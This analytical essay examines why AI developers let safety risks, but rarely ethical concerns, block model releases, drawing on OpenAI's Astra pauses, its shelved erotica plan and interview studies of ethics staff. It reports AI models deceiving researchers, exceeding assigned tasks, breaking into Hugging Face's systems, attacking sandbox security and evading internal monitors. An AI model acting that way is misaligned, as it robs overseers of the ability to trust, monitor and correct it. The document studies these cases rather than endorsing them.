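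OpenAI held back a model because of deceptive behavior. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 and expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

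In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used tests of deception mainly to track progress. By September 2026, deception could help to stop the release of a flagship model. The change shows that a concern can become grounds for blocking a release within a year and a half as models become more dangerous. A chatbot's deception may mislead one user, but an agent that can also break into computer systems could use deception to hide an attack. The case cannot show that a contested question of values can block a release. Although "lying" and "cheating" are moral words, deception is hardly contested here, because few people think a model should deceive its own developers.

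### The plan for erotica

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had made the chatbot restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now relax the rules because it had reduced the serious problems. After criticism, he wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films.

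Many of the objections were about harm rather than indecency. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, argued in the *New York Times* that the company should publish evidence that it had fixed the mental-health problems before relaxing any restrictions. The investor Mark Cuban doubted that parents would trust the age checks. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI's own advisers on well-being had warned of unhealthy emotional dependence and of minors getting access.

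OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to early 2026 while it improved how it estimated users' ages. In March 2026 it postponed the feature again, to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

Each side described the issue in the way that helped its case, which fits Gieryn's account of boundary-work. Altman presented the restriction as a moral judgement that a company had no business making for adults, while his critics presented it as a question of evidence about children and vulnerable users. If the labelling claim is right, the critics could have an effect only after moving the argument from morality to safety.

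The delays fit that reading, but they also fit simpler ones. The obstacle OpenAI named in December was a measurable software fault. If ten million minors used a chatbot and its age check mistook 5% of them for adults, half a million minors would have access, whatever anyone thinks about erotica. In March, OpenAI cited priorities, which points to commercial interest. The feature was also optional, so holding it back cost OpenAI much less than holding back a flagship model would have.

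Even so, this is the best case in the table against a strong form of the consequence claim. A dispute that was at least partly about emotional dependence and sexual content ended with OpenAI withholding a product before release, although no framework made those concerns grounds for blocking one. Nobody had to show that thousands of people would die. OpenAI's leaders could have stopped the feature at any point, but neither the objectors nor any published test could have forced them to.

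### Astra and the pauses of 2026

An OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills went wrong in summer 2026 when the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on work that involved executing code or using tools with possible internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

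Astra had played no part in the break-in, but on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from separate tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) linked the slowdown directly to the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk.

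OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out a danger, although it had launched the GPT-4o update because nobody could confirm that the update was dangerous. Rudner's argument can justify some of that difference, since a cyberattack could do lasting damage, while OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in days.

The cut-off also depends on how much harm a delay would do. People were already using an earlier version of GPT-4o that worked well, so delaying a personality update by a week would have done them little harm. If a bad launch would have been nine times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the cut-off was a 10% chance of a serious fault, and unease among several experienced testers might have been enough to reach it. Severity therefore justifies a stricter rule for cyber risk, but it doesn't fully explain why the testers' doubts counted for so little.

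Before releasing Astra, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks. In a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

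OpenAI added monitors that can stop a task when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. It warned customers that these monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company accepted a worse product for paying customers to reduce risk. In April 2025 it had done roughly the reverse, giving users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

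Technical concerns did not always stop a release, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The model was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI released Astra anyway, citing other tests in which the model broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The framework set no minimum for how easy a model must be to monitor, so a published threshold may matter more than whether people call a concern technical or ethical.

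The September pause was broader than the one in the summer. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and called for rules that would bind its rivals too. We can't tell from the pauses whether OpenAI's leaders would accept a similar disadvantage over discrimination or dependence, because they haven't publicly faced that choice.

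### Partial releases

A company that is worried about a model can release it to some users before others. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only OpenAI's testers had the most advanced cyber functions at first, and the company planned to extend these later to people who defend computer systems.

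Anthropic similarly divided its models on 1 September, launching Claude Fable 5.1 and reserving the related Mythos 5.1 for chosen organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's staged launch with Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, points out that Google also limits some cyber tools to vetted defenders, so the models that ordinary businesses can buy are deliberately less capable than the companies' best.

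According to the same blog post, the US government, not the developer, cut off access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026, and access returned in July with the government involved. A company that restricts a model after such an intervention may be trying to avoid another one.

Selective access suits cyber risk because some users legitimately need the dangerous ability and a company can verify who they are. With sycophancy, no obvious group of customers needs a model that flatters them. The nearest equivalent to vetting is an age check, which the plan for erotica relied on. A company can vet a few hundred security teams by hand, but it would have to check the ages of hundreds of millions of users automatically and accept some mistakes. This difference could lead a company to treat cyber risk and sycophancy differently even if it took both equally seriously.

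In July 2025, OpenAI delayed for a second time an open-weight model, a kind of release that gives up all control of access. Altman announced a few days before the new launch date that the model needed more safety tests. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reproduces the announcement. In The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, Altman explains that once the weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The delay is direct evidence that a company is more cautious when a release is hard to reverse, but Altman did not specify which risks the extra tests covered, so they may or may not have included bias or emotional dependence.

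### Blocks that nobody sees

The public record probably undercounts the ethical concerns that stopped a release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year before the sycophancy episode, and it had not planned to announce the sixth in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. If testers had persuaded the company to hold back that update and retrain it, nobody outside would have known. A pause to a flagship model is much harder to hide because customers, investors and journalists are waiting for the model.

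Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI published a detailed account of the GPT-4o update only after users had complained in public. With Astra, OpenAI announced the concern itself, but it had not given a launch date beforehand, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the release was delayed. Georgetown Law's brief raises two questions that OpenAI did not answer in its public accounts: who approved the GPT-4o update, and what score would have been good enough to launch it. The brief also found no independent verification, as of July 2025, that OpenAI had carried out the fixes it promised.

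Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, since adding or removing one would change the proportions considerably. They are also not independent. Four come from OpenAI within about two months in 2026, when the company was responding to closely related containment failures. A better comparison would cover every launch decision at a company, including routine ones, and the concerns staff raised before each, but no company publishes such a record.

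Some holds on AI releases become known only through leaks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Staff disagreed about whether the problem could be fixed. Some favoured keeping future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

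The sources were anonymous, and the report does not establish how many employees shared their view. A claim that a model is too powerful to release can also advertise the company that built it. But both companies' replies were broadly consistent with the account. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic disclosed the delay to pre-training that appears in the table. Mills describes worries about models that cheat on their training, hide their reasoning and resist control, but does not mention employees asking to hold back a model over bias or emotional dependence.

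Anthropic's spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A model used only inside a company can still deceive its developers or break out of a test environment, though it cannot make millions of users dependent on it. If the companies keep their strongest models for their own use, a safety check at public release will come too late for the risks that worry these employees most.

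## What ethics and safety staff say about their power inside companies

Researchers have been asking technology workers since at least 2019 what happens when they object to a product. Most interviewees worked on fairness, privacy or transparency rather than the dangers that worried Mills's sources, and many worked at companies that do not develop frontier models. Their accounts are still relevant to the labelling claim because they describe how ethical objections succeed or fail before a launch.

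For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) did fieldwork in the technology industry and interviewed 17 people, all from companies with more than 1,000 employees. They call their subjects "ethics owners", because in corporate language a project's owner is the person responsible for completing it across several departments. Most led teams or had ethics in their job description, but they struggled to say where in the company ethics belonged. Legal, policy, safety and product design departments could each claim part of it, which in Abbott's terms left the jurisdiction unsettled.

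Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can judge moral questions for themselves, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best products. Checklists and bias-detection software fit these beliefs well, unlike a proposal to drop a profitable product.

### Persuasion instead of authority

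Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did so in their own time. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, so some interviewees got attention by asking colleagues to imagine what investigative journalists would write.

By 2022 more companies had specialist teams, but the teams still relied on persuasion. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff, and about 40 hours of observation at industry talks and workshops. Product teams were usually friendly, but ethics staff could not require them to change anything. Ethics staff therefore found out who had influence in each team, looked for allies among middle managers and took care not to ask engineers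 for too much. As a result, whether a team fixed a problem could depend on personalities. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racially biased algorithms, but he said that ethical problems rarely came up and that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team.

Ethics staff also tended to join projects late. If collecting better data for a model takes 12 weeks, a team that joins 20 weeks before the launch can recommend it without delaying the release. A team that joins 4 weeks before the launch has to ask for an 8-week delay, which it usually has no power to require.

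*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One engineer had learned to recommend only fixes that product teams could still apply at the end of development. An applied scientist who joined a major launch with three months to go was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That scientist's company already had ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

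A senior sponsor can make up for some of this weakness. Ahlawat and colleagues describe executives who gave ethics teams staff and money and backed them in arguments with product managers. But a team may lose that support when its sponsor leaves or the company reorganises. One intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three managers in three months. Several of Ahlawat's interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs, and one volunteer took over some of the work of a senior colleague whose job the company had cut.

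Staff without formal authority may have to risk their careers to stop a launch. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company because he expected to have to blow the whistle, without protection, if he found a serious problem close to a launch. Others mentioned Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studied bias at Google. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) recounts that Google fired her in 2020 while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Google maintained that she had resigned.

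Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop in which 13 groups redesigned an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted employees, oversight committees, investors and board members to have a veto that nobody could overrule. Not all ethics staff want that much power. The scientist with three months before launch thought product managers should make the final decision, since they also had to consider a model's cost and benefits to users. Many of Ahlawat's other interviewees also saw their job as supplying information. Some may have lowered their expectations to fit their position, while others may sincerely believe that a specialist in one kind of harm should not decide alone.

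### Turning a concern into a number or a legal risk

Product teams work towards numerical targets, such as revenue or time spent on a site. A manager can show that a new feature raises one of these numbers, but an ethics team often has to predict a harm that nobody has measured. One of Ali's interviewees tried to prove that a platform would lose more money by leaving harmful features alone than by restricting them. He never saw anyone at the company find strong enough evidence to prove this.

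When ethics staff offered engineers software for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they needed, and the staff often had no answer. OpenAI's testers had the same problem with their doubts about GPT-4o. Measuring a concern can help get it taken seriously, but can also narrow it. Widder argues that the prestige of numbers pushes aside what people report from their own experience. A company might therefore learn how often a chatbot flatters its users before it learns how the flattery affected them.

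Ethics staff also present their concerns as legal risks. Ahlawat and colleagues found this the most effective way to change a product, and one interviewee said that a single lawyer could override any number of unhappy executives. But the law covers only some concerns. At one company, a team that had worked on explaining algorithms to users had to spend its time on compliance instead. A public scandal could temporarily give ethics staff unusual power over a product.

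If neither law nor scandal helped, staff could argue that a fairer product was a better product. One of Ali's interviewees went further and usually avoided the vocabulary of ethics: "I very rarely say 'fairness' or 'ethics' or anything like that." This is some of the most direct evidence for the labelling claim, since she changed her words expecting it to matter. But by offering to help a team make a better product, she also gave it a commercial reason to listen, so we can't tell from her account how much of any effect came from the new label and how much from the new reason.

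Evidence from engineers suggests that the commercial reason matters a great deal. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly software engineers, about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee had raised two concerns about software errors. Colleagues thoroughly investigated the first, a fault in simulations of construction cranes, because several cranes had recently been in serious accidents. The second was an instruction to round down property coordinates, which would have wrongly denied some people certain types of insurance. The engineer proposed flagging borderline cases for another check, but the client refused, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer.

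Both concerns were technical and had plausible fixes, but only the insurance concern required the client to change something it had asked for. Widder and colleagues found more generally that concerns were harder to resolve when they challenged an organisation's goals. An employee of a payday lender thought it pointless even to object to the business itself. The study suggests that an objection can fail because it conflicts with an employer's goals, even when the problem is technical. Because participants chose to take part, the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

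### More formal jobs

Ethics work has become more formal since the first of these studies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early ones, individual employees often looked for bias on their own initiative or after a scandal. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs and routine fairness tests, and some companies set staff performance targets for documenting how models behave.

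Some of these procedures can hold up a release. Ahlawat and colleagues describe companies where a product must pass several reviews and ethics staff can insist on essential changes before launch. The reviews were optional at first and became compulsory once senior leaders supported them. The older view that ethics staff can rely only on charm is therefore out of date at some companies.

Even so, Deng and colleagues conclude that organisational support remains uneven. Law does not always ensure this support. They cite studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned qualified people to do it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) notes that many employees now have official responsibility for these issues, but cites a large body of research in which leaders resist them.

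Disagreements over ethics are common in software generally. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 68 of 181 respondents said an employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that over half of 421 surveyed developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. These surveys do not show whether the software was harmful or whether anyone tried to stop it.

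### Which came first, the label or the weak position?

Interviews cannot establish whether ethics teams lack power because their issues are labeled "ethics", or whether issues get that label because nobody with power has taken charge of them. Executives may see bias as a question of values and so give it to a team that can only advise. Or a company may give the problems it has to solve to its lawyers and security staff, then call the rest "ethics".

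One of Metcalf's interviewees defined ethics as whatever lies outside regulation. If people use the word that way, ethical issues will lack formal backing by definition, and an issue that gains it will stop being called ethics. This may have happened to privacy. It is plainly a matter of values, but after Europe and California passed privacy laws, companies came to treat it largely as compliance. One of Ahlawat's interviewees listed privacy review beside security review as an ordinary part of a release.

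The staff Ahlawat interviewed could explain in detail how they had measured a problem, but many knew little about how product managers then weighed it against other aims. A manager who refuses a delay may think the concern is too political, the evidence too weak or the delay too expensive, and may tell the ethics team only one of these reasons.

The samples may also be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated may have been too afraid to take part. Other methods could help, but researchers have seldom used them. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues examined, 106 relied on interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

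### Axon's board and Microsoft's reviews

Two cases from 2022 show how much an ethics group's power depends on its formal position. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to.

In spring 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop armed drones to stop mass shootings, and its chief executive, Rick Smith, proposed installing them in schools. This went well beyond the trial the board had rejected. After a public outcry, Smith paused the project on 5 June, and nine of the board's twelve members announced their resignations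 the next day.

The vote did not stop Axon, because the board could only advise. The protests and the threat of resignations probably had more effect, although the members who resigned gave up whatever influence they had over later decisions. Axon had followed the earlier advice on face recognition as long as it agreed, but remained free to change its mind. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with face recognition.

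Members of Axon's advisory board worried about constant surveillance of schoolchildren, a moral objection, and doubted that a drone could stop a gunman, a practical one. Axon overrode both objections, so the case is better evidence that advisory boards are weak than that ethical arguments are weak.

Microsoft staff had to refer projects involving "sensitive uses" to the company's own Office of Responsible AI. These were uses that could affect someone's access to things such as jobs or credit, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. After reviewing its facial analysis tools, Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would stop offering functions that guessed people's emotions, gender or age from their faces. It closed them to new customers at once and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. Customers who wanted to identify people by their faces had to apply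 for approval.

Natasha Crampton, who led the office, said that experts did not agree on what emotions are or on whether a facial expression means the same thing in different places and groups. This objection is partly scientific, since a tool that cannot detect what it is meant to detect does not work. But Crampton also told the *New York Times* that sorting people into two genders was inconsistent with the company's values. Ethical concerns therefore contributed to the company's decision to withdraw a commercial function, which is evidence against any claim that such concerns can never block a product.

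However, Microsoft had already been selling the functions for years and may have earned little from them. The European Union had also proposed a law covering emotion recognition the year before. Microsoft kept some of the functions for an app that describes the world to blind people, so the review limited the technology's uses without rejecting it altogether.

Nine months later, Microsoft laid off a separate team that had helped designers apply the company's ethical principles. Widder recounts that the company defended the layoffs by saying it had moved other ethics staff into its product groups. Staff in those groups can raise a concern earlier, but they may work for the manager whose launch they want to delay. The Office of Responsible AI survived, but Microsoft, which had earlier withdrawn a product on ethical grounds, now had fewer people who could raise ethical objections.

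### Whether safety staff have firmer authority

Staff who test for catastrophic risks have some advantages over the ethics staff in these studies. At OpenAI, a model's test results must reach the Safety Advisory Group before a launch, and capability thresholds give engineers the kind of target that fairness teams often could not provide. But the group only advises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' policies, gave OpenAI 75% for explaining how it makes go/no-go decisions, but zero on the criterion of having a management-level risk committee, because OpenAI's framework does not mention one.

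Technical safety teams have also lost resources and sponsors. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded a team that advised on its readiness for more powerful AI. The disputed closure of its catastrophic-risk team in 2026 would fit this pattern.

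OpenAI treated Superalignment as one of the hardest technical problems in its field, so the team's failure to get what it needed can't have been because its work was labeled as ethics. The work was expensive and would not produce results until much later, which put the team at a disadvantage against products that were nearly ready to launch.

More recent complaints come from Anthropic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress tests, stayed, but he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If that is his view, his seniority evidently does not let him stop the work that worries him,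 though he may also think that stopping one company would not help.

OpenAI delayed Astra and reportedly cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found dangerous abilities or behaviour. Ethics staff have no comparable record of holding back a flagship model. Safety staff therefore seem to have more influence over releases, even if executives make the final decision. This may be partly because safety staff can point to a written threshold, much as ethics staff can point to a law.

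Safety staff may also have more bargaining power as employees. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, examined safety experiments, collaborations between researchers, and job advertisements. It describes AI safety as a "space between fields", where researchers with mixed credentials connect universities and companies. People who can easily move between the two can threaten to leave, which some ethics staff cannot do. But because the field has no fixed qualifications, a company can also replace its critics with people from many backgrounds, and no outside professional body can forbid the replacements from approving a launch.

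People who study emotional dependence may be at a further disadvantage because researchers differ over which evidence they value. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, so companies may differ. If technical staff at companies hold similar views, they may give less weight to a study of lonely users than to a score on a hacking test, even if the researchers who produce each call their work safety.

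Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions staff challenged, how many changed as a result and how many were stopped. If companies gave separate figures for bias, emotional dependence and cyberattacks, outsiders could compare how often each kind of objection succeeds without relying on staff's memories.

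## Counts of research and testing, and experiments on labels

Staff can describe how one objection failed at one company. To look for a wider pattern, researchers have counted papers, collaborations and published tests. Their results depend heavily on how they sorted work into AI safety and AI ethics.

### Who works with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard those that were not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. Mixed papers made up 9.5% of the total.

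Of the pairs of authors who had written a paper together, 83.1% were from the same field.

The method produces some of that result. If two people write a paper on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), its safety keywords count towards both authors' labels, so co-authors tend to get the same label. Under the strict definitions, a pure safety author could not be linked to a pure ethics author, because their joint paper would make at least one of them mixed. Links between the fields must therefore involve people who had worked on both, and 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed.

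A second network, which links papers that share an author, largely avoids this problem. The figure there was 71.2%, and it would have been roughly half if authors had ignored the division between fields. Of the links from safety papers, 46.5% led to other safety papers.

The keyword lists also depend on judgements about which field a subject belongs to. "Interpretability" and "testing" are safety keywords, while "deepfakes" and "misinformation" are ethics keywords. A study of fake videos that mislead voters could therefore count as ethics, although Google DeepMind treats harmful manipulation as a severe risk alongside weapons. When Roytburg and Miller checked the lists on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the lists matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41.3% and 56%. They later used the language model to remove many irrelevant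 papers, but still assigned the rest to a field by keyword.

Researchers in the two fields were somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. But such a chain connected only 15% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers were no closer to each other than to safety researchers. The study is good evidence that researchers specialise, but weaker evidence that they form two closed communities.

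### What the papers discuss

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they built a set of 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A paper on teaching models human values therefore counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT and as safety if a listed laboratory wrote it. Sorting by source can exaggerate the overlap between the fields, whereas sorting by keyword is more likely to exaggerate the gap.

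A language model then rated how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. It classed 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". The study defines this as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the ratings show only that a paper did not discuss the other field in any depth. A paper on facial recognition may have no reason to mention models that seek power. It is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual without the same figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields.

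The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between the authors' ratings and the model's was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons and changed some of their own ratings.

The two fields share many problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. The 59 papers that seriously connected the fields mostly discussed values. About 31% of these "bridging" papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. None dealt with robustness against attacks, which 20% of disengaged papers covered.

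The same seems to be true of discrimination. Papers that engaged with the other field, or at least combined its concerns with their own, named discrimination or toxicity as a risk more often than disengaged papers, but less often offered methods for measuring or reducing unfairness. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own. If they are real, a company that wants a release test for bias would learn more from papers that stay within one field than from papers that try to unite the two.

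Even a sharp division between researchers would not explain why companies let some risks stop a release and not others. Biologists and computer-security specialists presumably seldom write papers together either, yet risks from both fields can stop a release at OpenAI.

### What companies choose to study

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort these into eight categories. Company research was increasingly about alignment and testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

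Strauss and colleagues put each paper in only one category, which affects these totals. Several papers on sycophancy and persuasion were counted under alignment, so a company that studies flattery as a fault in training appears to be doing engineering, even though it is studying how a chatbot affects people. They also left out system cards, the reports in which companies publish many of their tests, so companies may have tested for bias despite the lack of company papers on it.

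Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion" to find work that was not visible in the categories. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on these behavioural subjects, about 0.4% of each group's output. None dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for much of the neglect of risks that appear after release, but these cannot be the whole explanation, because universities have no chatbot to sell and published the same small share. Access to data may matter more, because only the companies can see how people use their products over months.

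They also say that companies now treat bias as part of a model's personality, something to correct before release, whereas critics have looked for unequal results among the people who use the model. This change makes bias look more like an engineering problem. If an engineering label were enough to let an issue block a release, bias should have gained some of that power, but the main frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still leave it out.

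### What developers report at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored how much detail each gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. A score of 0 means the source reported nothing, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means a concrete result and 3 means enough detail to understand the test properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

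That gap exaggerates the difference in quality. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each subject, so they included a study of bias because it tested for bias. They included a developer's report because the company had released a model, and scored the report 0 on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a source describes a test, not how good the test is.

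Changes over time are more informative, because they compare developers' reports with one another:

| Models released in | Number of models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| January–March 2024 | 18 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 0.61 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
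| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Reporting on bias fell and then recovered in the last quarter of the study. That quarter included only 11 models, so a few careful developers could have produced the recovery, but it still weakens the case for a steady decline.

Environmental cost is a useful comparison because difficulty of measurement cannot explain the decline in reporting on it. Electricity use is a physical quantity that several developers had already reported, yet reporting fell and did not recover. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

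Sources covered sensitive content, which includes hate speech and violent material, more consistently than any other subject. What counts as hateful is contested and varies between cultures. Companies test for it anyway because, according to the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed, business customers fear being embarrassed by an offensive chatbot. An issue that involves value judgements can therefore get thorough testing when customers care about it, but these figures do not show whether a bad result could stop a release.

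The interviews also partly support a political explanation. A different developer said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". This is close to the labelling claim, because the developer's reason is how people see the issue, not how much harm it does. But the researchers interviewed only ten people, and the same developer also said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

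Reuel and colleagues did not score tests for weapons or hacking, so their study cannot show that developers report those more fully than tests for bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) allows a rough comparison, because it checked which public benchmarks the developers of seven leading models had reported. Nearly all of them gave results for general ability, such as coding and science questions. Most entries were blank for benchmarks on responsible AI, which included BBQ (social bias), Cybench (hacking) and WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons). Developers were therefore leaving out public tests of risks that can stop a release, as well as tests of bias. Stanford HAI points out that companies also run internal tests, which outsiders cannot easily compare.

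### How tests and thresholds reinforce each other

A company can rarely set a threshold without a test, because a threshold has to specify which result counts as failure. Once the threshold is set, staff have to run the test on every covered model and replace it when models become too good for it to be informative. Nobody has to do that work for an issue without a threshold, so a poor test may stay in use for years, and the company can cite it as the reason for not setting a threshold.

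The remark that evaluations often depend on regulation or business metrics fits this account. Google DeepMind's work on manipulation fits it too. The company announced a threshold in September 2025 and described its testing method in March 2026, though it may have begun work on the method before it set the threshold.

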